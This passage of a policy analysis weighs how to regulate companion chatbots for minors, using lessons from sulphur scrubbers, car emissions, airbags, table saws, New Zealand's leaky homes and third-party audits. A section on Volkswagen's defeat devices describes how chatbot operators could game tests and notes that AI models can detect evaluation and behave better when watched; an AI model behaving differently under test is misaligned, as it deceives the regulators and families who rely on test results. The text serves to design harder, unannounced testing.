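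Popp linked patents to records of 180 scrubbers to see whether inventors responded to this difference. The scrubbers that plants installed changed markedly:

| | Under the 1979 rule | Under the 1990 law |
|---|---|---|
| Scrubbers in the study | 41 | 26 |
| Rated at exactly 90% removal | 44% | 12% |
| Rated at 95% or more | 17% | 73% |

The inventions changed too. Four years after it was granted, a typical patent from before 1990 saved each plant about $4,100 a year in running costs (in 1982 dollars) but had almost no effect on how much sulphur dioxide a scrubber removed. A typical patent from the 1990s saved about $6,400 and raised the removal rate by 0.024 percentage points. Inventors obtained about 66 such patents a year, which together raised the rate by about 1.6 points.

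The comparison has weaknesses. The 26 later scrubbers were on plants that the 1970s standards did not cover, probably older plants that added scrubbers late. By then plants could also switch coal instead, so those that chose scrubbers may have had the most to gain from high removal rates. Popp adjusts for coal prices and other differences, but 26 scrubbers is a small sample.

In *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) dispute that emissions trading was better for innovation. They found that the best scrubbers could remove 95% of sulfur dioxide by 1989, and that most of the improvement in performance and capital cost came before the 1990 law that introduced trading. They credit the earlier standards, which gave inventors customers. London power stations had used scrubbers since 1926 and the US government had funded research since 1955, yet inventors filed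 no more than four relevant US patents a year before 1970. After Congress required national air quality standards that year, they never filed fewer than 76 a year.

Operators also learned by using the equipment. Early scrubbers clogged so badly that workers sometimes cleared them with jackhammers or dynamite. Running costs fell by 17% each time the total electricity generated by plants with the main type of scrubber doubled.

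Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate what scrubbers could do from what plants bought. By 1989 a plant could buy a scrubber that removed 95% of sulfur dioxide, but the 1979 rule gave it no reason to. Some disagreement remains, because even when Popp allowed inventions 17 years to have their full effect, the older patents contributed almost nothing to removal.

The 1979 rule also provides some evidence of lock-in. Patents on coal cleaning fell steeply once cleaning could no longer satisfy the standard for new plants, and they did not recover after 1990, when plants could use cleaned coal again. The loss may have been small, since Taylor and colleagues consider coal cleaning a low-potential technology. The trading system closed off a different line of research. In the 1980s, inventors were developing cheaper "dry" scrubbers because they expected a law requiring moderate cuts at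 every plant. The 1990 law removed most of the market for these scrubbers because low-sulphur coal was cheaper.

Patent counts are imperfect evidence for this. Taylor and colleagues found that new laws explained 39% of the variation in patenting and public research spending explained only 4%, but they chose the years in which they expected inventors to respond to each law, which makes a good fit easier to obtain. A study of another pollutant, nitrogen oxides from power plants, supports their broader conclusion. It found that innovation in Japan, Germany and the US came only after strict rules, though Hounshell, one of Taylor's co-authors, also took part in it.

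If scrubbers are a guide, a law that required chatbots to detect 90% of suicidal messages would produce cheaper ways of detecting 90%. Legislators who wanted 95% would have to reward operators for exceeding the requirement or raise it. Taylor and colleagues suggest reviewing standards about every five years and tightening them as technology advances. Popp mentions a possible drawback, what economists call the ratchet effect: if regulators raise the standard whenever firms improve, firms have a reason not to improve. A legislature could avoid this by publishing the increases in advance, so that an operator's progress did not affect its future obligations.

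### The 90% cut in car emissions

Congress set fixed targets of this kind in the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by 90% by 1975, and nitrogen oxides by the same amount by 1976. It was unclear how they would do it. Senator Edmund Muskie, the bill's chief Senate sponsor, said industry would have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time", according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006).

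The law allowed any technology, and most carmakers chose the catalytic converter, which uses metals such as platinum to turn exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases. No new car had one in the 1974 model year, but more than 80% did in 1975 and all did by 1980. The early converters treated only hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. The three-way converter, which also treats nitrogen oxides, became the main type in 1981, helped by sensors and computers that kept the mix of air and fuel within a narrow range.

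This change shows the advantage of regulating the outcome. If Congress had required the 1975 converter by name, it would have had to amend the law before carmakers could replace it with the better one. But in addition to the outcome rule, regulators had to require unleaded petrol, because lead made converters less effective. A chatbot operator may similarly depend on other companies, for instance if it needs a phone's operating system to supply the user's age bracket.

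Carmakers fought the deadlines and won several delays. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) reports that regulators set weaker interim limits for 1975. In 1977 Congress postponed the full cut in hydrocarbons to 1980 and in carbon monoxide to 1981, and relaxed the final limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. Even so, Lee and colleagues conclude from patent data that the standards led carmakers and their suppliers to innovate.

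*Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares these standards with a plan for airbags that went much worse. In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed making carmakers protect passengers automatically in a crash. The final rule set deadlines of 1973 for front seats and 1974 for the rest. Like the emissions standards, the rule required a result, which the agency measured with a dummy in a 30 mph crash. Carmakers had introduced airbags by 1973, but airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. Gerard and Lave attribute the difference to politics and the regulatory process, and reject the explanation that airbags were more complex or expensive.

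It was also important whether carmakers believed a deadline would hold. Vinsel explains in *Establishing the State of the Art* that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the emissions standards for one year, but a longer delay required an Act of Congress. The car safety agency, NHTSA, could postpone its own rule. Carmakers therefore had more to gain from lobbying NHTSA than the EPA, according to earlier work by Gerard and Lave, as summarized in Lee, Hounshell and Veloso's *Innovation and Technology Policy* (2007). Lee and his co-authors think this explanation is incomplete, because the fact that an early airbag existed does not show how hard it was for carmakers and suppliers to develop a good one.

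Companies can also judge the same threat differently. General Motors and Ford invested heavily in emissions research, but Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that regulators would enforce the law, according to a summary of Gerard and Lave (2005) in *Innovation For A Low Carbon Economy* (Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2008). If enough firms hold back, regulators may not enforce the deadline, because a government is unlikely to shut down an entire industry for missing it.

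A credible deadline does not guarantee that anyone will find a solution. Kohler and colleagues quote Gerard and Lave's warning that "it is not possible to force invention", and add that a mandate can target the wrong technology. *Complexity and Anticipatory Socio-Behavioral Assessment of Government Attempts to Induce Clean Technologies* examines requirements for electric vehicles, digital television and more efficient light bulbs, and finds that all three brought delays, confusion and at best partial success. The National Research Council's definition of a technology-forcing standard reduces this risk by including only technology already shown to be feasible in an experiment or pilot.

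### Table saws and one company's patents

An outcome rule can favour a single technology even if it never mentions one. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) estimated in *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2017) that 30,800 people went to an emergency department in 2015 after touching the blade of a table saw. Since 2004, a company called SawStop had been selling a saw that detects the electrical properties of a finger, stops the blade and pulls the blade below the table quickly enough to prevent serious injury.

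In 2003, people associated with SawStop petitioned the commission for a rule requiring this kind of protection. The commission eventually proposed a performance test. A probe simulating a finger would approach the spinning blade at one metre per second, and the saw could cut it no deeper than 3.5 mm. Any design that passed would have been legal. But SawStop, and later the company that bought it, owned patents on the technology, so other manufacturers might have had to pay for a licence or find a different method.

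That problem followed the proposal until it failed:

- **October 2011:** The commission began the rulemaking, eight years after the petition.
- **May 2017:** It proposed the 3.5 mm test.
- **October 2023:** Commissioners voted 3 to 1 to publish a revised proposal, according to CPSC (2023).
- **January 2024:** The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) asked for all available information on licensing costs. The office represents small businesses within the federal government.
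- **September 2025:** The Federal Trade Commission called for the proposal to be dropped, and the CPSC formally withdrew it on 29 September in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal.

Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’* reports that the Federal Trade Commission said the proposal would require manufacturers to use one company's patented technology. The text required only a result, but the objection reflected how few ways there were to achieve it. By then the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had new leadership, and its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* said that rules reducing competition and innovation were no longer priorities. If the CPSC decides to pursue a table saw rule again, it will have to issue a new proposal.

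SawStop's petition shows that an outcome rule, like a required technique, can give a company a commercial reason to lobby for it, but the rule can still be a good one. The consumer group quoted by Woodworking Network estimates that there are nearly 55,000 blade injuries a year, including 4,000 amputations, at a cost of more than $4 billion. The commission's injury figure is much lower, but even that could justify paying for licences. Patents also expire, so a rule that favours one company at first need not do so permanently.

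Chatbot regulators could face the same problem with age assurance. The best facial age estimation product in the May 2026 government tests wrongly passed 1.7% of people close to 17, so a law capping this error at 2% might have given one or two companies control of the market. Before setting such a limit, a regulator could check that several independent suppliers can meet it, or require the leading supplier to license its technology on reasonable terms.

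### Chatbot rules that could age badly

Most of the state laws are written as if a user opens an app, types for a while and closes it. Voice companions, always-on devices and chatbots that start conversations do not fit that pattern.

| Provision | New kind of product | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Washington's notice at the start of an interaction and every hour | A companion that sends short messages all day | The minor gets a notice with every message or hardly any, depending on when an interaction begins |
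| Oregon's reminder after three hours of continuing interaction | The same companion | The reminder may never fall due |
| New York's limit on using personal information from earlier sessions | Earbuds that are always listening | A session may have no clear end |
| California's default setting that turns push notifications off | A speaker in a bedroom that starts talking by itself | The setting may not cover speech |
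| New York's ban on suggesting that a chatbot is human | A voice that laughs, sighs and hesitates | The ban still applies, but nobody knows which sounds break it |
| California's risk assessment before a substantial modification | A companion that can buy things or message people | The operator must assess the new danger, though it decides at first whether the change is substantial |

Rules that depend on a screen, a timer or a session are the most fragile. A pendant without a screen can't display the hyperlink Oregon requires, and the state's timed reminders could fail without anyone noticing. A companion might message a 13-year-old forty times between breakfast and midnight without holding a three-hour conversation. Oregon's law would not require the operator to remind her, even though she would have spent much more of her day with the chatbot than a boy who talked to it for one long evening.

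Bans on harmful replies adapt more easily, because encouraging suicide is just as harmful in speech as in text. But they can also cover things legislators did not consider. New York may have unintentionally banned realistic voices for minors, since almost any natural-sounding voice could suggest that the speaker is alive. A ban that applies only to a chatbot's statements may also fail to cover its actions. If a companion orders painkillers for a suicidal teenager without saying anything, a prosecutor would have to argue that the order itself facilitated self-harm.

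Process rules may stay relevant longest because they require an operator to assess the product it is about to release, including features that did not exist when the law passed. This advantage depends on how well the operator does the assessment.

Changes in technology can also alter which products a legal definition covers. General assistants that gain memory and start asking unprompted questions about feelings will come closer to meeting Oregon's narrow definition of a companion, so the law could cover more products each year without amendment. Operators could respond by removing the unprompted questions, which would take their products outside the law.

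### Whether any law has produced a new safeguard

There is no clear public example of a company inventing a chatbot safeguard because a law required it. Crisis referrals, break reminders and time limits all existed in other products before legislators required them for companion chatbots. Most of the laws spread existing techniques to companies that had not adopted them. That can be valuable, as it was with the third brake light, but it does not force companies to develop new technology.

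The threat of a law may have had more effect than the laws themselves. Taylor and colleagues found a burst of patents for controlling sulphur dioxide in 1988, when Congress was considering acid rain bills that it did not pass. OpenAI announced its alerts to parents while California's legislature was finishing two chatbot bills, but the Raine family had sued the company only weeks earlier, so it is unclear from the timing whether the bills or the lawsuit mattered more.

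Colorado's "technically feasible" standard for measures against sexual content is close to technology-forcing, but operators have no duty to invent better filters. If a better filter would cost more, an operator may prefer that nobody invents it.

A forcing rule could instead target a known weakness, such as the 52% failure rate Mock and colleagues found in detecting indirect signs of suicide risk. A law on the 1970 model would require operators to cut that rate by 90%, to about 5%, within a few years, and let them choose the method. It would also need to limit false alarms.

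Legislators would first need evidence from a pilot that a 5% failure rate was possible without too many false alarms. They would also have to decide who could extend the deadline. If the attorney general could do so alone, operators might put their effort into lobbying that office, as carmakers did with NHTSA. Chatbots also improve quickly without any such law, so if the failure rate fell to 5% by 2030, legislators could not credit the rule unless progress was slower on similar problems it did not cover.

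### How quickly legislators can change a rule

Lock-in does less damage if legislators correct their mistakes quickly, and California has been quick. Governor Newsom signed Adam's Law, which replaces SB 243's duties towards minors, about eleven months after he signed SB 243. The three-hour reminder will end after exactly one year in force. Leaving technical detail to an agency does not guarantee speed. The federal scrubber requirement lasted from 1979 to 1990, and the safety commission spent 22 years on table saws without producing a rule.

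California's speed is a limited precedent. Legislators acted while the deaths of teenagers were in the news, and they may lose interest before the technology changes again. They also weren't responding to the discovery of a better reminder. Adam's Law keeps a repeated AI notice on a looser schedule, and its new default settings could also become outdated.

An operator with a better safeguard may also have to wait for more than one state to change its law. If each of the twelve states that required a crisis referral protocol by September 2026 had an even chance of updating its law in any given year, independently of the others, the chance that all twelve would have done so within two years would be (1 − 0.5²)<sup>12</sup>, or about 3%. Within five years it would still be only 68%. Operators could run different versions in different states, but many would find it simpler to keep the old safeguard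 everywhere until the last state had changed its law. An equivalence clause in each law would shorten the wait, though Montgomery and colleagues caution that such clauses create uncertainty for firms and encourage less innovation than a true outcome rule.

Easy amendment can also discourage investment. The carmakers' experience suggests that companies invest in difficult new technology when they believe a deadline will hold, and operators that have watched California rewrite its rules in eleven months may reasonably expect the next deadline to move. Legislators could reduce this problem by fixing the required result and its date in the statute, where only another statute can weaken them, and letting an agency update the list of accepted techniques as products change.

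## What it costs to check results, and how tests fail

A required result with a firm deadline protects minors only if someone can check whether operators have met it. Coglianese warns that outcome rules can work badly, and create new problems, when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. *Summary Assessment*, the last chapter of the National Academies' 2018 report, advises regulators to consider their resources for ensuring compliance before they choose a type of rule.

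Every type of rule needs some checking, but different people pay for it.

| Type of rule | What someone has to check | Who pays most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Whether the safeguard is there and works as described | The regulator, but the cost is small |
| Outcome | How often the chatbot gives a forbidden reply | Whoever has to prove compliance or breach |
| Process | Whether the operator assessed its risks and followed its plan | The operator, which pays its own staff and any auditor |
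| Duty of care | What happened to one child, and whether the operator could have prevented it | The family, the operator and the courts |

The cost of an outcome rule depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. If an operator must pass a test before launch, it pays for the test and recovers the money from users or advertisers. If New York's attorney general must prove that a chatbot flatters children, taxpayers pay for the investigation, and a state with a small budget may never start one.

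Checking also costs more once the parties disagree. Coglianese's essay *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, in The Regulatory Review, points out that both businesses and environmental groups have sued the EPA over its emissions limits, although flexible rules are supposed to cause less conflict. The California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), an analysis of a bill that ran parallel to Adam's Law, puts the cost of running a courtroom at about $1,000 an hour. At that rate, a three-week trial with six hours of hearings a day would cost the state about $90,000, not including either side's spending on lawyers and expert witnesses.

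### Monitors on chimneys

The 1990 acid rain programme shows how well an outcome rule can work when measurement is automatic. Its tradable permits depended on an accurate count of the tons of sulphur dioxide each plant emitted.

1. The plant submits a monitoring plan and has its monitors certified.
2. The monitors record the concentration of the pollutant and the flow of gas every hour. Multiplying the two gives the amount emitted.
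3. The plant sends the data to the EPA electronically every quarter.
4. After the end of the year, the plant has 60 days to buy any permits it still needs, as EPA (2015) explains. Its permits must then cover its emissions.

Enforcement mostly meant subtracting a plant's permits from its emissions. A plant that emitted 10,000 tons and held 9,900 permits was 100 tons over, and the 1990 law set an automatic penalty of $2,000 a ton, about twenty times the low price at which permits later traded. Nobody had to prove that the extra 100 tons had damaged a lake, or that the plant's managers had meant to exceed their allowance. If a monitor broke down, the rules required a deliberately high estimate for the missing data, so the plant had good reason to repair it quickly. In 1995, the programme's first full year, plants emitted about 40% less than the cap allowed.

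The monitors were expensive, but their cost is hard to separate from that of the other equipment. *Electric Utility Phase I Acid Rain Compliance Strategies*, a report by the US government's energy statistics agency (EIA), gives combined capital costs for pollution controls and monitors at six utilities, ranging from $10 to $216 per kilowatt of capacity in 1993 dollars. For a 500-megawatt plant, that is $5 million to $108 million. At the cheapest utility, the monitors alone must have cost less than $10 per kilowatt, but the range doesn't show the average cost of a monitor or the monitors' share of total spending.

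EIA also notes that the monitoring requirement was costly partly because it gave plants less choice. A plant could cut its sulphur dioxide in several ways, but it had to measure what was left with a continuous monitor or an EPA-approved alternative. The flexible rule on emissions therefore depended on a fairly rigid rule about measurement technique. Choosing a monitor also takes work because, according to an EPA cost manual, EPA (2020), the choice depends on the gas, the legal limits, the accuracy required and the maintenance, so each installation is different.

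Companion chatbots meet some of the conditions that made this work.

| Condition at power plants | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|
| The pollution leaves through a few chimneys | Mostly met, because replies pass through the operator's servers unless the model runs on the user's own device |
| Everyone agrees on the quantity, which is tons | Not met, because whether a reply is harmful depends on the child and the conversation |
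| Technicians can check a monitor against gas of known concentration | Partly met, because experts can grade sample conversations, but they often disagree |
| Data reach the regulator automatically | Possible, but the state laws do not require it |
| The penalty follows from arithmetic | Not met, because courts must decide what counts as a violation |

Time limits are the easiest to monitor automatically. An operator's servers already record when a conversation starts and stops, so California could require an automatic quarterly report of how many children's accounts went over two hours in a day. The same system could count missing AI notices. It could not count replies that made a child more dependent on the chatbot, because no instrument measures that effect and trained clinicians do not agree closely enough for their judgments to be used instead.

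### Engines that recognised the test

Diesel emissions also had a precise numerical limit, but regulators measured them in a laboratory, on a driving cycle that manufacturers knew in advance. In two separate episodes, engines passed that test but polluted heavily on the road, as Coglianese and Nash describe in *The Law of the Test* (2017).

In the 1990s, heavy trucks began to use electronic engine controls. The official emissions test imitated stop-and-start city driving, but trucks spent much of their time at a steady speed on highways. Manufacturers programmed their engines to change the timing of fuel injection during steady driving, which saved fuel but produced more nitrogen oxides. In 1998 seven manufacturers settled federal claims over more than a million engines, at a cost of about $1 billion. Regulators added steady-speed tests and emissions limits that applied across most ordinary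 driving.

Volkswagen went further, with software that used signals such as speed and steering wheel position to recognise a laboratory test, and turned the emission controls fully on only during one. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company evaded the US standard for seven years, according to The Regulatory Review. The scheme began to come to light after researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to test diesel cars on ordinary roads. One of the Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the limit.

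A chatbot operator could do the equivalent of either. It could train the chatbot on a regulator's published test conversations until the chatbot passed, or cheat outright by giving a slower, more careful model to accounts that appeared to belong to testers and a cheaper one to everyone else.

Researchers have found that some advanced AI models can often detect when they are being tested, and that some behave better when they do. Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to behave differently in tests, and investigators could eventually find those instructions in the software. A chatbot could learn to behave differently in tests during training without anyone intending it, and investigators would find no such instructions. A law that punished only deliberate cheating would miss this. It would be more useful to hold the operator responsible for any large gap between test results and ordinary use,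 whatever the cause.

These episodes are a reason to test more carefully, but only a weak reason to prefer rules that mandate techniques. Coglianese acknowledges that firms can game any kind of regulation. For example, an operator required to show a break reminder could show it in pale grey letters. But he argues that outcome rules may make the problem worse, because firms that can choose their own method can look for one that passes the test without achieving the intended outcome.

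### A dummy the size of an average man

A test can also mislead when nobody cheats. The dummy in the early US airbag test was the size of an average adult man and wore no seat belt, so an airbag had to inflate very quickly and forcefully to stop a body that heavy. The airbag could hit a small woman sitting close to the wheel, or a child in the front seat, while it was still inflating.

US safety officials attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to frontal airbags in low-speed crashes. Most of the dead were passengers, and more than 90% of those passengers were children or infants. Many were unbelted or in the wrong kind of seat. In 1997 regulators let carmakers fit less forceful airbags. In 2000 they adopted new tests, phased in from 2003, that used dummies representing a small woman, an infant, and children of three and six.

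Frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives in the US by 2017, so the original standard did far more good than harm. But an average can hide a danger to a small group, which is a serious problem for a chatbot test meant to protect vulnerable children. In the invented example below, a law allows harmful replies in no more than 1% of test conversations.

| Group | Share of conversations | Harmful replies |
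|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable teenagers | 5% | 10% |
| Other teenagers | 95% | 0.1% |
| All teenagers | 100% | 0.6% |

The chatbot passes comfortably, although one conversation in ten with a vulnerable teenager contains a harmful reply. A regulator could avoid this by setting a separate limit for each group, as the later airbag tests did, but it would first have to know which groups to include. A test built around articulate 15-year-olds may show little about how the chatbot responds to a nine-year-old, a teenager with autism, or one who mixes English and Spanish. Clinicians can write scenarios for those children, but the AI system that plays them may still write like an articulate 15-year-old.

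Coglianese calls this kind of failure "tunnel vision", in which the regulator tests one goal and the company sacrifices another. The airbag example also shows that a regulator may be slow to notice. The dummies were changed only after children had died, even though crash reports linked each death to an airbag. By contrast, nobody routinely investigates whether a chatbot contributed to a teenager's self-harm.

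### Houses that rotted from the inside

New Zealand's building code failed more slowly. The Building Act 1991 replaced many detailed instructions with required results. For instance, outer walls had to keep out water, but builders could choose how. Many used a smooth cladding with little or no gap behind it for moisture to escape, on houses with small eaves and untreated timber frames. Water got in around windows and joints and rotted the frames.

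Local councils and private certifiers approved these houses, partly because a new wall that leaks can look perfect from the outside. The code also required a building's structure to last at least 50 years, which no inspector can test when the building is new. Officials had to judge the design in advance, and many did so poorly. A 2009 estimate for the government put the number of affected homes at about 42,000 and the cost at NZ$11.3 billion. By the time owners discovered the damage, many builders had gone out of business, so owners and councils paid much of the bill. A new Building Act in 2004 tightened oversight of the authorities that approve buildings and introduced licences for builders.

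Emotional dependence could stay hidden in a similar way. A chatbot might pass every test at launch, and its effect on a 13-year-old who talks to it every evening might be visible only when she is 16 and has no close friends. By then the company may have closed or replaced the model several times. The harm is also harder to trace than in New Zealand, where an expert could open a wall and see that water had rotted it. Nobody can examine a lonely 16-year-old and identify the chatbot as the cause. But a chatbot is easier to fix, because an operator can correct it for every user in one update, whereas each house needed its own repair.

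The National Academies recommend that regulators and companies collect data on precursors to disasters, such as near misses in pipelines. These may be too loosely connected to disasters to justify a legal limit, but they can show whether a regulator's measures are having an effect. For a chatbot, one precursor would be a harmful reply that the operator's filter caught before the child saw it. If caught replies rose from 200 to 900 a month after an update, the regulator could ask what had changed, even if no child had come to harm, but the number would be a poor basis for a fine, like California's count of crisis referrals.

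### What California expects to pay

California's legislators received only rough estimates of what Adam's Law would cost the state. In May 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee expected "significant" one-time costs for writing audit regulations, "major" annual costs for reporting on the audits, and an unknown cost to the courts, but it gave no dollar figures. It had no objective count of the operators in California, and cited an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide.

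Analyses of other bills are more specific. The Assembly committee's analysis of AB 2023 covers similar duties. The California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) estimates the cost of an earlier version of that bill, which required outside audits. The California Legislature also published the Department of Justice's estimate for AB 1064, the vetoed bill on harmful capabilities, and an analysis of SB 69, a proposal to build the department's general expertise in AI.

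| Bill | Work for the state | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, with audits | A state department's role | Minor, within existing budgets |
| AB 1064 | Enforcement by the Department of Justice | About $500,000 or less, which the department could not absorb |
| AB 2023 | Writing audit regulations | At least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, once |
| AB 2023 | Enforcement staff | At least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year |
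| SB 69 | Legal and technical AI staff at the Department of Justice | $3.8 million in 2025–26, then $7 million a year |

None of these figures is a cost estimate for the final text of Adam's Law. Legislators removed the audit regulations and the annual report, the main costs the Senate committee identified. The attorney general's office must still open a public complaints system by 1 January 2028, and it will need staff time to read the audit summaries it receives.

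The department could not give the committee an estimate of its enforcement costs for AB 2023, and the bill analysis states that it would probably incur none if it did not enforce the law. A legislature can therefore pass a demanding statute at almost no cost to the state, and a low estimate may mean that nobody will check compliance.

If an operator saves $1 million by skipping safety tests and its negligence affects 1,000 children, the maximum total penalty under Adam's Law is $5 million, assuming one negligent violation per child. The expected penalty is less than the savings whenever the chance that the state catches and penalises the operator is below 20%. An office that can investigate five of 100 apps a year has at best a 5% chance of catching any one of them, which makes the expected penalty at most $250,000. Higher penalties would help only against companies that could pay them.

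Private lawsuits add to that threat. They also move part of the cost of checking from the state to families.

### European audits and the fees of auditors

Adam's Law makes large operators pay for outside audits, which reduces the burden on the state. The California Chamber of Commerce and four other business groups argued against this, citing Europe's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. They wrote that companies subject to that law had faced a shortage of qualified auditors, spent millions of dollars on outside fees, and ended up in a "continuous loop of auditing". They also argued that audits need clear standards, and that no auditing firm has the expertise to judge how a platform affects children when academic researchers have not settled the question.

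The complaint about the loop accurately describes the European law, which requires an audit at least once a year. But that duty applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a few million dollars is a modest expense for companies of that size. The coalition did not name a company, break down the fees or compare the safety of platforms before and after their audits. Platforms have to publish their audit reports, but these give the auditor's opinion on whether a company met its duties, not evidence of whether fewer children came to harm. The cost claim is therefore plausible but imprecise, and the claim that audits generally do not advance safety has been neither proved nor disproved.

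California legislators also responded to part of the complaint. The enacted law requires an audit every two years instead of every year, as Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, had recommended. It lets an operator use one audit for a set of comparable chatbots, and reuse an audit it commissioned under another law if the scope is substantially similar.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, TechNet argued that audits do not necessarily make products safer than thorough internal testing does, and said legislators had removed them from SB 243 after companies explained the costs and the risk to trade secrets. Forty-two state attorneys general, however, wrote to AI companies asking them to accept independent audits that state and federal regulators could review. Internal testing may well be better informed, but an operator that finds an expensive problem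 has a reason to understate it.

An outside auditor can have the same incentive if the company it audits chooses and pays it. The best evidence comes from an experiment with industrial pollution in Gujarat, India, by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013). Factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other auditors to repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories in that group also reduced their pollution. The experiment suggests that audits can work and that how auditors are chosen and paid matters a great deal. However, the auditors were measuring chimney emissions, where a second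 measurement could show that an auditor had lied.

In California, by contrast, operators choose their own auditors and may restrict their note-taking and copying or make them read documents on the premises. A separate law, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors, bars auditors with a conflict of interest from conducting audits, and lets the state remove those who break the rules. The successive digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that legislators weakened one safeguard. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, while the final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while taking part in the audit.

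Operators may also have to commission the first audits before the rules for auditors fully apply. Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 in September 2026, so it should be in force by 1 January 2027. If it is, Adam's Law leaves the rules on auditors' independence largely to AB 1405, as GovBuddy's copy of the text shows. But AB 1405's register of auditors need not open until 1 January 2029. The ban on unregistered auditors starts that day, which is also the deadline for the first audits of existing chatbots. Operators will have to commission those audits during 2028, possibly from firms that have not registered and that AB 1405's detailed standards do not yet bind. Adam's Law would still require an "independent third-party auditor", but in the first round that phrase may be the main safeguard of auditors' independence. The agency could reduce the problem by opening the register early.

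Accountants will probably do some of the audits. Their professional body in California argued that their licence already covered this work, and AB 1405 exempts them from some of its requirements. Accountants are used to checking whether a company followed its own procedures, but an accounting firm would have to hire people with different skills to judge whether a chatbot responded safely to a child with an eating disorder.

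### Small operators

The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, told the Assembly committee that risk assessments and audits would cost small companies disproportionately. Fixed costs do have this effect. An audit that costs $3 million every two years would average 0.3% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year and 30% for one that earns $5 million. A smaller product would probably need a less expensive audit, but the cost wouldn't fall in proportion to revenue.

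The temporary audit exemption in Adam's Law addresses this objection, but it leaves small operators' products mostly unchecked. Operators can also write one risk assessment for a set of comparable chatbots, which helps a company that offers 50 characters built on the same model.

A state could instead test the small operators itself. Because testers can run simulated conversations by computer, most of the cost is the time of the people who check the results. The figures here are invented but not extreme:

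- The state runs 3,000 conversations with each app, and an AI judge flags 30 of them as harmful.
- Three clinicians read each flagged conversation, and also a random tenth of the others, to look for harmful replies that the judge missed. That makes 327 conversations.
- Each reading takes 15 minutes at $100 an hour, so each conversation costs $75 to check.

Checking would cost about $25,000 per app, or $2.5 million a year for 100 apps. That is well below the $7 million a year the Department of Justice wanted for its AI programme, but the state would also have to pay people to write the scenarios, manage the tests and defend the results. A legislature could charge large operators most of the cost and test start-ups' apps for free.

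### Harder tests to beat

Unannounced testing is the most direct way to catch products that behave better under test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. After that scandal, US and European regulators made more use of road tests. A chatbot regulator could open ordinary accounts, pose as teenagers and talk to the app that children actually receive. Operators might still recognise testers by their payment details, internet addresses or repeated phrases, so the regulator would need varied accounts and devices. Age checks make this harder, because a tester posing as a 14-year-old may need matching documents or a phone account. The law would have to allow testers to give false details, since operators' terms normally forbid it.

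Keeping the test conversations secret would make it harder to train a chatbot to pass. The regulator would still publish the standard, the topics and some old test conversations, as examination boards do, so that operators knew what was expected. Testing a chatbot means sending the test messages to the operator's servers, so they would not stay secret for long and the regulator would have to replace them regularly.

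The regulator could also compare results on published and new test conversations to detect operators that had trained their chatbots for the test. If a chatbot failed 2% of 500 published conversations and 9% of 500 new ones of equal difficulty, the gap of seven percentage points would be almost five times its standard error (about 1.4 points), and very unlikely to arise by chance. The regulator would still have to show that the two sets were equally difficult, perhaps by running both on older models that had not been trained on either.

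Neither method shows what happens when real children use the product. Reviewing real conversations would, but random sampling is inefficient because serious failures are rare. If 1,000 of a million conversations contained a harmful reply, a random sample of 2,000 would find about two. The regulator could first use software to pick out the 20,000 most worrying conversations. If those included 600 of the 1,000 harmful ones, a random sample of 2,000 from that group would find about 60. The regulator would still need a random sample of the other 980,000 conversations to estimate what the software had missed.

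Reviewing children's real conversations intrudes on privacy much more than using a test account. Children tell chatbots about abuse, sexuality and self-harm, and removing a girl's name does not make a conversation anonymous if it mentions her school, her stepfather's job and the day she was in hospital. A teenager who learned that officials might read her messages might stop asking for help. A reasonable scheme would have independent reviewers read extracts on a secure system, ban police and immigration officers from using the material, delete the copies after scoring, and allow an exception only when a child is in immediate danger. Even with these safeguards, regulators should probably use this method only when simulated tests, complaints or incident reports have already given them a reason to look. Adam's Law does not establish such a review, but it would not prevent one, because it lets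 operators use children's personal information to protect users' safety or comply with the law.

Outside researchers could do some of this work at little cost to the state. Legislators removed a provision of Adam's Law that would have given researchers access to audit data, after the business coalition warned that sharing it with academics and advocacy groups would expose sensitive information and invite conflicts of interest. Those concerns are stronger for audit reports, which may describe trade secrets, than for tests of a product that anyone can download. The 42 attorneys general asked companies to let academics and civil society groups test systems before release, without retaliation, and publish their findings without company approval.

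That request includes the protection researchers most need. The West Virginia team could test a Volkswagen without the company's permission because anyone can drive a car with a monitor in the back. A researcher who tests a companion app needs an account, and the operator can close it. A legislature could bar operators from closing the accounts of researchers who register with the state, follow a published protocol and do not collect other users' data. Registration would have to stay confidential, because an operator that could identify those accounts could give them its safest model.
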